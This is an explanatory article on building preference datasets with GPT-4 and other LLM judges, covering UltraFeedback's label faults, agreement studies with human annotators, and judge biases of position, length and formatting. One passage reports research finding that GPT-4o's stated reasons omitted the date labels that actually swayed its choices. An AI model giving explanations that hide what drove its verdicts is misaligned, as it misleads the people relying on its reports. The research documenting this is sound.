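$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m)$$

The margin grows with the difference between the two average ratings, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. In the example, B and D are 2.0 points apart and B and A only 0.25, so the reward model has to put a larger gap between its scores for B and D than between those for B and A to reach the same loss.

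Developers who train with DPO often take a single pair from each prompt. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual UltraFeedback rule as pairing the highest-scoring answer with a random one of the other three. B would therefore be the chosen answer, and A, C and D would be equally likely to be the rejected one. Pairing B with D teaches the model to prefer a good answer to a poor one, but pairing B with A teaches it to prefer caution to detail, a label that a different weighting would have reversed.

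UltraFeedback also has no rating for safety. *Helpful or Safe?*, a paper from 2026, compares the chosen and rejected labels of 500 random UltraFeedback pairs with the scores of other models. Two general reward models agreed with 73.0% and 74.6% of the labels. A scorer trained to assess safety agreed with only 45.2%, slightly less than chance. The labels are therefore a poor guide to which answer is safer, and a reward model trained on them would need other data to learn to judge safety.

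### Errors in the released scores

Argilla, a company that makes software for reviewing datasets, found the best-known fault in UltraFeedback while studying the version that a Hugging Face team had used to train a chat model called Zephyr. In that version, answers were chosen by the overall scores from GPT-4's critiques. When Argilla's staff sorted the chosen answers by score and read some from the top, they found answers with a perfect 10 next to a very negative critique.

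Argilla found hundreds of these cases, reported the fault to the UltraFeedback team, and later narrowed the suspect examples down to about 2,000. That is under 1% of the answers, but they do disproportionate damage. No other answer can score higher than a false 10, so an answer with one will almost always become the chosen answer.

Argilla switched to the average of the four aspect ratings instead of waiting for corrected scores. This changed the chosen answer on about half of the prompts, whereas two random picks from four answers would differ 75% of the time. The faulty scores account for few of these changes, since 2,000 examples correspond to at most about 3% of the prompts. Most of the changes must come from ties for first place or from real disagreement between GPT-4's two sets of scores for the same answers. GPT-4's choice of the best answer therefore depended heavily on how Cui and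 colleagues had asked for it.

Argilla trained its own model, Notus, with the new labels and otherwise followed Zephyr's recipe. Notus won 91.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, against 90.6% for Zephyr, and scored 7.30 on MT-Bench, against Zephyr's 7.34. Changing half of the chosen answers made almost no difference to these results, possibly because many of the changes were between answers of similar quality, so either choice would have had much the same effect on training.

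Researchers at Ai2 pointed out that UltraFeedback includes prompts from TruthfulQA, which developers use to test finished models. Argilla warned that the TruthfulQA results of Notus and Zephyr were therefore probably inaccurate. Cui and colleagues had checked for overlap with three sets of chat prompts and removed 48 matches, but had not checked other tests.

The Hugging Face collection *preference datasets for dpo* lists three corrected versions of UltraFeedback by Argilla. The first uses the averaged ratings, the second also removes the TruthfulQA prompts, and the third keeps every rejected answer instead of a random one. Two developers who report training on "UltraFeedback" may therefore have used different labels for half of their prompts.

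None of these versions has new ratings. *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) scored the pairs in five open datasets with a separate reward model. In UltraFeedback and three of the others, including the human-rated HelpSteer, the model gave the chosen answer the higher score in only 70 to 80% of pairs. The model also makes mistakes, so the remaining pairs are not all mislabelled. But some UltraFeedback pairs have equal ratings for both answers, so the choice between them was arbitrary.

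Anyone labelling with GPT-4 can do a quick check for errors in extracting scores, such as the false 10s, by sorting the items by score, reading those at both ends, and comparing each number with the written reason. This doesn't show whether GPT-4's opinions are any good. That requires a comparison with human judgements, which Cui and colleagues made on a small sample.

### The designs of AlpacaFarm and Nectar

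Dubois and colleagues built AlpacaFarm so that researchers could test training methods on simulated feedback before paying for human labels. A single GPT-4 prompt gives more uniform labels than a group of crowdworkers, so a method that does well with those labels may do worse with human ones. AlpacaFarm therefore uses several simulated annotators and adds random noise to their choices.

If two annotators had identical preferences but each reversed a random quarter of their labels, they would agree on 62.5% of pairs (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25), close to the 66% agreement that Dubois and colleagues measured among their human annotators. Reversing labels at random makes the simulation more realistic, but in a benchmark it would only do harm, because every reversed label marks the worse answer as correct.

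In Nectar, which supplied the ranking data for the chat model Starling, GPT-4 ranks seven answers to each prompt. One ranking produces 21 pairs, compared with at most six from UltraFeedback's four answers, and requires no averaging rule. Like pairwise preferences, however, a ranking doesn't show how good the answers are or how much they differ in quality. The 21 pairs are also not independent, so if GPT-4 mistakenly ranks the worst answer first, six of them are wrong.

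### How open projects label preferences in 2025 and 2026

UltraFeedback is still in use. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares reward models trained on different open datasets. The one trained on UltraFeedback averaged 68.8 across seven benchmarks, about the same as one trained on a newer Tülu 3 mixture (68.7) and well above one trained on the first HelpSteer (61.7). People labelled HelpSteer, but it is smaller than UltraFeedback and had only one annotator per answer, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4's labels are better than human ones.

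Newer projects often use the same method with a different model as the judge. Argilla's software for repeating the pipeline of Cui and colleagues uses the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo in its example. It collects one overall rating instead of four to save requests, which drops the first of the original measures against noise. In another guide, Argilla uses Llama 3.1 70B, an open model that a developer can run without paying OpenAI.

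Jin and colleagues used both kinds of judge to build a Chinese dataset. Sixty-five models answered each prompt, giving 2,080 possible pairs. To cut the cost, they used an algorithm that sorted the answers into five groups by similarity and kept one from each, always including GPT-4's answer. This left ten pairs per prompt, or 20 comparisons when each pair was judged in both orders. They chose comparisons over single ratings because the ratings had often tied in early trials.

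GPT-4 and five open models labelled the pairs. On a sample of 300, each open model agreed with GPT-4 on between 91.6% and 95.3% of pairs. Jin and colleagues used only GPT-4's labels in the final dataset, citing its leading performance. For a second set of 50,929 prompts, written by DeepSeek-V2, they used only the open models as labellers because GPT-4 would have cost too much.

Melikidze and colleagues reduce the amount of labelling instead. They collect answers from 30 open models and use a reward model to predict how good each answer is and how uncertain that prediction is. One of their methods then picks the two answers that could plausibly be furthest apart in quality. An LLM judge rates only these two, scoring each separately from 1 to 5 on four aspects, and the answer with the higher average is preferred. They train the reward model on the new labels before selecting the next batch.

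Their methods matched or beat the older ones with as little as a sixth of the labelled data. But the methods are designed for training, where a wide gap in quality gives a clear signal. A benchmark made this way would probably be too easy, which is why RMB leaves out pairs whose ratings were far apart.

Other projects use no judge. For the reasoning models in *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 had two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, one with 32 billion parameters and one with 0.6 billion, answer 200,000 prompts, and always marked the larger model's answer as chosen. An UltraFeedback-style pipeline needs a varied pool of models, and Ai2 found too few open ones that show their reasoning. DPO training on such pairs raised an early model's average score from 70.3 to 72.9. Training the same model to imitate the chosen answers lowered it to 64.5, so the useful information lay in the contrast between the chosen and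 rejected answers. For its ordinary chat models, Ai2 got further gains by adding pairs labelled by a judge.

The weakness of this shortcut is that the label always points to the same model. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how much a superficial feature, such as the use of headings, then gives away. If the feature appears in a share $p_c$ of the large model's answers and $p_r$ of the small model's, someone who looks at nothing else can guess the label with accuracy

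$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

Suppose the large model's answer is always preferred, and it uses headings in 80% of its answers while the small model uses them in 30%. Picking the answer with headings, and guessing when both or neither have them, is then 75% accurate, and collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't lower that accuracy. With many models in the pool, a model that often uses headings sometimes writes the better answer and sometimes the worse one, so headings are less useful for predicting which answer is preferred.

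Melikidze and colleagues found that a small Ai2 model gained 4.8 points on average from training on answers from many models, paired using an LLM judge's labels. When the answers to each prompt came from the same two models, it lost 0.1 points on average across several such model pairs. Using more models without a judge recovered part of the difference for most of the models they trained, so the variety of answers matters as well as the judge. They also found that labelling pairs by model size worked for DPO but not for training reward models. Such labels would be a poor basis for a benchmark, because a reward model could identify the larger model's answer by its style.

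## Measuring how well GPT-4's labels match human judgements

GPT-4's labels can replace human ones only if they mostly lead to the same conclusions. Researchers usually check this by having people and GPT-4 label the same answers and counting how often the labels match. A few have trained models on each kind of label and compared the results.

### The MT-Bench agreement study

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* reported the check that made GPT-4 labelling respectable. Six models answered the 80 MT-Bench questions. They ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, then compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 compared each pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. When both judges picked a winner, GPT-4 and a person agreed 85% of the time, compared with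 81% for two people.

With ties included, agreement drops to 66% between GPT-4 and a person and 63% between two people. The higher figures leave out more than a third of the comparisons, probably the hardest ones. Every MT-Bench question also has a follow-up, where GPT-4's small lead disappears when ties are included. GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time on the follow-ups, and people agreed with one another 67% of the time.

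Leaving out ties can also hide differences between judges. On 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 matched the visitor's choice 87% of the time when both picked a winner, close to the 83% for GPT-3.5 and 84% for an early version of Claude. But GPT-4 and the visitor both picked a winner in 63% of cases, compared with 51% for GPT-3.5 and 48% for Claude. With ties included, agreement was 64% for GPT-4, 54% for GPT-3.5 and 53% for Claude.

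Agreement also depends on which models wrote the answers. GPT-4 agreed with people on about 70% of untied comparisons between the most evenly matched models, rising to nearly 100% as the gap in strength widened. The 85% figure is an average that includes many lopsided pairs, such as GPT-4 against LLaMA-13B. Someone building a benchmark of close pairs should expect agreement nearer to 70%.

GPT-4 agreed with people more often than people agreed with one another, but this doesn't make it a better judge than a person. Any labeller without unusual tastes of its own has an advantage in this comparison. Suppose that 90% of people prefer answer A in some pair. Two people picked at random will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), while a labeller that always picks the popular answer will agree with 90% of people.

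A stricter standard is how often a person agrees with the majority of the human voters. In the MT-Bench data, this was 90% without ties and 81% with them, whereas GPT-4 agreed with individual people 85% and 66% of the time. The human figures are slightly too high because each person's own vote counts towards the majority, but the gap with ties included is 15 points.

The researchers also showed people GPT-4's reasoning whenever its verdict differed from their vote. People found the reasoning reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some of the original votes may have been careless, but a fluent explanation can also persuade people of a wrong verdict. People who had agreed with GPT-4 saw no argument for the other answer, so the experiment can't distinguish between these two causes.

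### Checks on UltraFeedback and on summaries

Cui and colleagues ran a smaller check on 400 pairs of answers, only 100 of them from UltraFeedback and the rest from three test sets for chat models. Three students judged each pair as a win, a tie or a loss. On average, GPT-4 agreed with a student 59.7% of the time, and the students agreed with one another about 56% of the time. Random choice among the three options would give 33% agreement.

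GPT-4 agreed with the majority vote of the three students 68.6% of the time. Each student agreed with the majority vote of the other two students and GPT-4 only 60 to 63% of the time. Because the majorities were made up differently, the comparison doesn't show that GPT-4 reflected the students' shared view better than a student did.

Cui and colleagues also compared the win rates their chat models received from GPT-4 and from the students. The averages were close, at 67.3% and 64.3%, because large differences on individual test sets cancelled out. On UltraChat, GPT-4 put the win rate at 61.0% and the students put it at 46.3%, while on Evol-Instruct the figures were 57.1% and 68.1%. They differed most on reasoning tasks such as mathematics and coding, where GPT-4 recorded more losses and fewer ties. When another expert worked out the correct answers, the results closely matched the students'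 votes, so the students were probably right.

*Direct Preference Optimization* compares GPT-4's judgements of Reddit post summaries with those of 25 volunteers. The volunteers compared summaries from several models with those of a baseline model trained by reinforcement learning, and GPT-4 made the same comparisons with two prompts. The simple prompt asked which summary better covered the important points. The other also asked which was more concise, because under the simple prompt GPT-4 favoured long, repetitive summaries more than people did.

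| | Simple prompt | Prompt that mentions concision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate of the DPO model | 47% | 54% | 58% |
| Win rate of a model without preference training | 27% | 32% | 43% |
| Agreement with a person on the DPO model's summaries | 70% | 67% | 65% |

The DPO model lost to the baseline under the simple prompt but won under the prompt that mentions concision. The concision prompt brought the win rates closer to the human ones, but on the DPO model's summaries, GPT-4's labels matched individual people's judgements slightly less often. This can happen because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in a win rate but still lower agreement. A developer who wants to rank two models might therefore choose the concision prompt. The better choice for a benchmark is less clear, because every wrong label counts and the difference in agreement was only three points.

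### Why the percentages are not comparable

| Check | Answers compared | Ties | GPT-4 and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, first questions | Six models of very different strength | Left out | 85% | 81% |
| MT-Bench, first questions | The same | Counted | 66% | 63% |
| UltraFeedback and three test sets | Many models | Counted | 60% | 56% |
| Summaries by the DPO model | Fairly close to the baseline | Left out | 67–70% | 65% |
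| Summaries by a weak model | Far below the baseline | Left out | 85–86% | 87% |

The gap between 85% agreement on MT-Bench and 60% on UltraFeedback is weak evidence that GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback's answers much less reliably. Treating ties differently changes the MT-Bench figure by 19 points on the same votes. The remaining difference could come from the prompts, how close the answers were, GPT-4's instructions or the human judges. The percentages also have different baselines, because random choice gives 50% with two options and about 33% with three.

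Comparing the last two columns is more informative. In every row, GPT-4 agreed with a person about as often as another person did. This is useful to someone who would otherwise pay for one human label per item, but it doesn't make the labels accurate. Where two people agree on only 56% of pairs, a single label from a person or GPT-4 poorly predicts what another person will prefer.

### Cohen's kappa

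Some agreement happens by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If two labellers give the same label to a share $p_o$ of the items, and chance alone would make them match on a share $p_e$, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The chance level depends on how often each labeller uses each label.

Suppose GPT-4 and a person agree on 80% of pairs, and each picks the longer answer half the time. They would agree on half of the pairs by chance (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

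Suppose GPT-4 and a human labeller agree on 80% of pairs, and each picks the longer answer 80% of the time. Out of 100 pairs, they both pick the longer answer on 70 and the shorter one on 10, and they disagree on 20. Two labellers who picked the longer answer 80% of the time, independently and without reading either answer, would agree on 68% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. Most of the agreement could come from a shared preference for longer answers.

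This correction works only if the labels record which answer was longer. Pairwise datasets usually record whether the first or second answer won, with the answers in random order. Each labeller then picks "first" about half the time, and the same verdicts give a kappa of 0.6. Relabelling the verdicts as "longer" and "shorter" before calculating kappa shows how much of the agreement a shared preference for length could explain. Even then, a low kappa doesn't prove that the preference is a mistake, because the longer answers may be better.

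Ties also affect how much agreement to expect by chance. The usual figure of 33% is based on labellers using all three options equally often. If they call a tie on only 10% of pairs and split the rest evenly between the two responses, they will agree by chance on 41.5% of pairs, which makes an agreement rate of 60% less impressive.

### Testing whether an LLM can replace a human labeller

Neither the agreement rate nor kappa has an agreed threshold above which an LLM can take a person's place. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test with a yes-or-no result. It works as follows:

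1. At least three people and the LLM label the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them.
2. The researcher sets one person aside. For each item, the researcher calculates how well the LLM's label agrees with the labels of the remaining people, and does the same for the label of the person set aside.
3. The researcher finds the share of items on which the LLM did at least as well as that person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the LLM. Items on which they did equally well count towards both shares.
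4. A statistical test checks whether the LLM's share is greater than the person's share minus an allowance, which reflects the lower cost of the LLM. Calderon and colleagues use an allowance of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
5. The researcher repeats this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The LLM passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

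In an invented example with 100 items, GPT-4 agrees with the other annotators better than Ana does on 15 items, Ana does better on 20, and they tie on 65. Ties count for both, so GPT-4's share is 80% and Ana's is 85%. If Ana is an expert, the five-point difference is well within the 20-point allowance, and GPT-4 wins. If she is a crowdworker, the allowance is only 10 points, and 100 items are too few to rule out a larger true difference, so GPT-4 doesn't win. An LLM can therefore pass while being somewhat worse than the people it replaces, especially if they are expensive experts.

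Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. At least one model passed with at least one prompting method on every dataset except a set of 120 MT-Bench comparisons labelled by three experts. On that set, GPT-4o with a basic prompt did at least as well as the expert set aside on 77% of items, but it didn't win against any of the three. Prompting it to reason step by step helped, but it still won against fewer than half of the experts on average.

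A failure may only mean the evidence is too weak, so this doesn't refute the 2023 result. Each of the 120 comparisons had labels from about two people, so removing one usually left only one person to compare with. Calderon and colleagues note that disagreement among people makes the test harder to pass. They also warn that researchers could misuse it by recruiting careless annotators, whom an LLM can easily match.

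The test requires the same people to label many of the same items, but preference data often comes from a large pool of people who each label only a few pairs. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a version that doesn't require knowing who gave which label. This version draws a random sample of items and three human labels for each, then makes a copy in which the LLM's label replaces one of the three. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha for both sets and repeats the process 300 times with new samples.

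The LLM passes if replacing the human label doesn't reduce agreement by more than a small margin. If $R_h$ is the agreement among the people, the default margin is

$$\varepsilon = 0.1 \times (1 - R_h)$$

For example, if agreement among the people is 0.40, the margin is 0.06, so agreement with the LLM included has to stay above 0.34. No more than about 5% of the random samples can fall below their own limits.

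Omar and colleagues first tried the test on simulated data, where they knew the correct labels. With 200 items, it accepted 98% of simulated LLMs that were more accurate than the people and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. The results were similar on one real dataset with known answers, a set of small photographs. The test accepted eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

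They then tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a prompt that asked for reasoning, 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed. This rose to 95 when each model used its best prompt, although choosing among several prompts gives a model more chances to pass by luck. Two versions of GPT-5.6 passed on 8 and 9 of the 17 datasets they could process, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20. Results varied greatly by task, from identifying the sentiment of restaurant reviews, where every model passed, to judging persuasiveness, where none did.

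The test is least informative on many kinds of preference data, because people often disagree about them and the margin grows with disagreement. In the simulations, even an LLM that answered at random could pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fell below this, particularly those with images, video and speech. MultiPref, which compares chatbot answers, was higher at 0.28. Replacing one human label with Gemini 3.1 Pro's raised agreement to 0.33, while using a GPT-5.6 model's label lowered it to 0.24.

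Both tests use human labels as the standard, so an LLM will pass even if its labels are wrong, as long as people make the same mistakes. For instance, people and the LLM might both accept a confident false statement.

### Modelling the differences between people and judges

An agreement rate shows how often people and an LLM judge differ but not which answers they differ on. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, use a statistical model to look for patterns. They assume that each answer has an underlying human score $Z^h$, and that the judge's score $Z^l$ is a rescaled version of it plus adjustments for other features of the answer:

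$$Z^l = \beta Z^h + \gamma^\top X$$

Here $X$ contains features such as length, and $\gamma$ measures how much more or less weight each feature has in the judge's scores than in people's. A value of zero means the weight is the same in both. A negative value for length means the judge tends to score the longer of two answers lower when people consider them equally good.

To estimate these values, Maia Polo and colleagues find the probability the judge gives each possible rating, either from its internal probabilities or by asking it 50 times. They convert the probabilities to a score, then find the values of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ that best predict the human labels.

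Maia Polo and colleagues applied this to six judges, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o mini, using about 2,800 rated answers from BiGGen Bench and 5,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. On both datasets, all six judges rewarded length less than people did. On Chatbot Arena, they also rewarded creativity less and bold text more. The differences were much smaller for GPT-4.1 than for its cheaper version, GPT-4.1 nano. There were no statistically significant differences on technical questions, but splitting the data had left fewer examples to detect them.

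The finding about length is consistent with judges favouring long answers, but less than people do. If so, a correction that removed a judge's preference for length altogether could make it agree with people less. The estimates are also associations, so people may be responding to something that tends to accompany length, such as useful detail.

With the same model, a small sample of human labels can correct a judge's output as well as check it. Maia Polo and colleagues fitted the model with between 20 and 320 human labels, leaving out the extra features. On average across the judges, the corrected probabilities predicted human labels better than the raw ones did.

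### Training on human and GPT-4 labels

Agreement rates count every mismatch equally, even though some affect training more than others. Labels that differ from human ones only on near-ties may do little harm, while a smaller number of consistent mistakes may bias the reward model. Training separate models on GPT-4 and human labels tests this more directly, although the datasets often differ in other ways that confound the comparison.

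Cui and colleagues trained one reward model only on GPT-4's ratings from UltraFeedback. It predicted the human choice on 66.8% of pairs, averaged over four human-labelled datasets. A second model, which was also trained on human labels from three of those datasets, averaged 71.0%. The human labels seem to have helped, but only on those three datasets. On the fourth, WebGPT, accuracy was 65.1% without the human labels and 65.2% with them. The human labels may have taught the model the prompts and annotator preferences of particular datasets more than a general sense of quality.

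In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, the researchers trained Vicuna-13B, a small, early open chat model, on 20,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena. On new votes from the same website, it agreed with the voter 85.5% of the time when both picked a winner, close to GPT-4's 87%. Like Cui and colleagues' second model, it had the advantage of training on data from the same source as the test.

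*Skywork-Reward-V2* compares the two kinds of labelling more closely. The team started with a trained reward model and a pool of public preference pairs with unverified labels. They had either LLMs or people check the pairs, trained a new reward model on those that passed, and measured its average score on several benchmarks.

| Who checked the pairs | Reported gain |
|---|---|
| LLMs alone | 0.1 points |
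| People | 2.3 points over the starting model |
| LLMs that saw similar pairs labelled by people | 0.9 points over LLMs alone |

People look far better than LLMs here, but they could use search engines and ask LLMs for advice, as long as they made the final decision themselves. A second experiment separated the effects of this help. The starting model scored 71.0. The score rose to 71.4 when the labellers saw only the conversation and the two answers, to 72.1 when they also had LLM-written notes on what a good answer should contain, and to 74.2 with the full procedure, including search engines and LLM assistants.

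Each group of labels covered a different set of pairs, and the team had found earlier that these sets could produce scores up to 0.6 points apart. The gains of 0.4 from unaided people and 0.1 from LLMs alone could therefore be noise. The full procedure made a much larger difference, so most of the benefit came from giving people better instructions and tools, and LLMs supplied part of both. The LLM labels came from a group of models, so the result doesn't measure GPT-4 alone.

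Better results after training on GPT-4's labels are also only weak evidence that the labels match human preferences. A chat model normally learns to imitate written answers before it trains on preferences. A 2024 analysis found that gains from GPT-4 feedback were mostly due to the use of a weaker model to write those initial answers. If GPT-3.5 writes the answers and GPT-4 labels the preferences, the chat model doesn't learn from GPT-4 until the preference stage. Much of the improvement may then come from learning from a stronger model, and a developer might get it more simply by having GPT-4 write the initial answers.

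### Agreement when people disagree

When a request has no correct answer, people can disagree without anyone being mistaken. If 60% of people prefer answer A and the rest prefer answer B, no single label can agree with more than 60% of them, and two people picked at random will agree only 52% of the time. A GPT-4 label that matches the 60% is as good as a single label can be, though it is still wrong for the other 40%.

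On the usual measures, an LLM scores higher when its labels match the majority's. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for labels such as A, B or tie, a judge that always gives the majority's label gets a perfect average score under their method. This is reasonable for a benchmark meant to represent the most common preference, but if the benchmark is meant to represent a varied group of users, high agreement with the majority can hide consistent disagreement with a minority.

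Omar and colleagues ran the replacement test on DICES-350, a dataset in which people of different ages, education levels, genders and races judged the safety of chatbot conversations. Four models, two of them versions of GPT-5.6, passed on the whole pool of annotators. When the researchers repeated the test within each of 13 demographic groups, only Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, passed in all of them. The other three failed among Latinx annotators.

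Testing each group separately requires at least three labels per item from every group, which most preference datasets don't have. For datasets without group information, Omar and colleagues suggest a stricter test, which an LLM fails if it raises agreement by more than the margin as well as if it lowers it, because labels that are more uniform than people's own conceal real differences between people. A benchmark builder with several human labels per pair can also keep the split, such as 60 to 40, and compare it with the probability GPT-4 gives each answer.

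## Biases that GPT-4's labels carry into preference data

Random errors in GPT-4's labels partly cancel out when a reward model trains on many pairs, but systematic errors don't. If GPT-4 regularly favours answers with headings, the reward model learns to reward headings, and a benchmark that uses GPT-4's labels gives it a higher score for doing so. The best-studied biases concern the order of the answers, their length, their style, and whether GPT-4 wrote them.

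### Order of presentation

An LLM judge may change its verdict when two answers swap places. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which this happens. Net position bias is how far the first position's share of wins lies from 50% when every pair appears in both orders. These measures can differ greatly. For example, a judge that picks the first position in both orders on 20 pairs out of 100, and the second position in both orders on another 20, has a flip rate of 40% but no net bias.

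*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites earlier studies that found flip rates of 25 to 50% across a range of judges, and tests 21 newer judges on MT-Bench. Net position bias was 4.5 percentage points for GPT-4o, 5.3 for GPT-4.1 and 8.3 for GPT-5.4, compared with 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. OpenAI's newer flagship models did no better than GPT-4o, although Norman and colleagues had switched off GPT-5.4's reasoning, which may have worsened its result.

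Position bias is also larger on harder comparisons. The median flip rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench, and GPT-4o mini's rose from 13% to 38%. Repeating the same prompt doesn't reveal this bias, because a judge that always picks the first answer gives the same verdict each time. Qwen 3 8B had both the largest position bias and the most repeatable verdicts of the 21 judges.

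Low net bias on one dataset does not guarantee low net bias on another. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, Claude Opus 4.6 changed its verdict after the two answers were swapped in 20 to 47% of comparisons, depending on which quality it was judging. Some of these changes were between a winner and a tie.

The direction of position bias can vary even for the same model. With GPT-4o mini as judge, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that the answer shown first won on 21 of 29 questions. But *BayesJudge* (2026) found that GPT-4o mini favored the second position when comparing summaries. Of the 329 comparisons where order affected its verdict, it chose whichever summary came second in 273.

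The layout of the prompt may explain part of this. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges, including GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini, compare summaries of 200 Guardian science articles. One version of the prompt placed the article before the two summaries, and the other placed it after them. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge tended to favour the summary next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured the second summary when the article came last, and favoured the first summary far more strongly when the article came first.

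When the judges had to pick a winner, their flip rates ranged from 24 to 53%. Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges fall back on position when they can't find a difference in quality. However, the two responses were barely more alike in pairs where the verdict flipped than in other pairs, at least on automatic measures of similarity.

A judge that chose at random would contradict itself on half of the pairs when the responses were swapped, so a higher rate means that position affects its verdicts. In Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), *Who Judges Matters*, four open-weight judges named different winners in the two orders on 55% of pairs, and Google's Gemma 2 did so on 79%.

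Tests with identical answers can make position bias look smaller than it is. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of identical answers, allowed ties, and found a net bias of at most 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. But *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) found that some judges called every identical pair a tie but still showed order effects when one of the answers displayed citations. Preference data consists of answers that differ, so identical pairs are a poor guide to the bias in it.

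The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders. Zarei and colleagues also allowed "equal" as a verdict and had the judges assess each criterion first. Together, these changes cut disagreement between the two orders by 44 to 65% in all eight combinations. This makes a judge more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. It also produces more ties, and dropping tied pairs makes the benchmark easier.

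### Length

Early GPT-4 was clearly biased toward longer text, as its judgements of Reddit summaries showed. Later measurements of length bias differ widely, largely because they measure different things.

In the Guardian experiment, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that produced a winner, although it was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. Some of those wins may have been deserved, since a longer summary can cover more of the article.

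Soumik tested judges for length bias by padding answers to about 2.8 times their length without improving them, so the right verdict was a tie. Each judge's score was the share of pairs where it chose the longer answer minus the share where it chose the shorter one. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was almost neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answer, at −0.12. When the shorter answer was a truncated copy of the longer one, all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

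Norman and colleagues concluded that length bias was now small, because the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. But that correlation doesn't control for quality. A judge could reward padding and still show no correlation if the shorter answers in the data happened to be better. Soumik's test, which is cleaner but used only 50 padded pairs, suggests that length bias now depends mostly on which model is judging, and that GPT-4o has little of it.

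Telling the judge to ignore length seems to have almost no effect. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) added such an instruction for four open judges in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, and at least 97% of the judges' decisions stayed the same.

Controlling the length of the answers works better. In the Guardian experiment, a program counted the words in each summary and kept sending it back to the model that wrote it, with the target length and how far off it was, until it was close enough. The average length difference between the winning and losing summaries fell to about one word, and the longer summary's share of wins fell from 74% to 57%. A single word can hardly sway a reader, so most of the remaining advantage probably comes from something that accompanies length.

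Matching the lengths of the two responses in a pair makes sense for a benchmark, because it stops a reward model from scoring well just by preferring longer responses. The case for doing this in training data is weaker, because extra length is sometimes useful, and on BiGGen Bench and Chatbot Arena, LLM judges rewarded length less than people did.

### Style over correctness

Soumik also wrote pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with markdown formatting such as headings and lists. The preference for markdown, scored in the same way as length, was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and +0.40 for Llama. It was only +0.10 for GPT-4o.

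Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so two people judged 30 of the pairs for comparison. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, compared with 53% for GPT-4o and between 73 and 97% for the other four judges. The human sample is tiny, but the gap between the people and those four judges is large. A developer who replaced GPT-4o with one of the four to save money could introduce a formatting bias that GPT-4o mostly lacks.

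The harm is greater when a judge favours presentation over truth. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) examines cases in which LLM judges picked the worse of two long research reports. In one, Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred a report with no references to one with 40. Its explanation praised the first report's specific claims, such as a "60.82% power reduction", while noting that the citations might not be real. In another, DeepSeek-V3 preferred the report that was four times as long because it had diagrams, code and clear headings. That report took its performance figures from a single blog, while the shorter one cited the official specification.

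A judge's written reasons may not reveal such influences. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad and colleagues (2026) labelled one of two factual answers as new and the other as old. Swapping the labels shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points, but its explanations never mentioned the dates.

Soumik tested several remedies on 400 MT-Bench comparisons with human labels. The best one asked the judge to reason step by step and score five criteria, and showed it the responses in both orders. This raised agreement with human labels by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but GPT-4o's gain was small and not statistically significant. The method records a tie when the two orders give different verdicts, and a tie counts as agreement if the human label is also a tie. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better use of ties rather than from reduced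 bias.

### How people and LLM judges weigh citations

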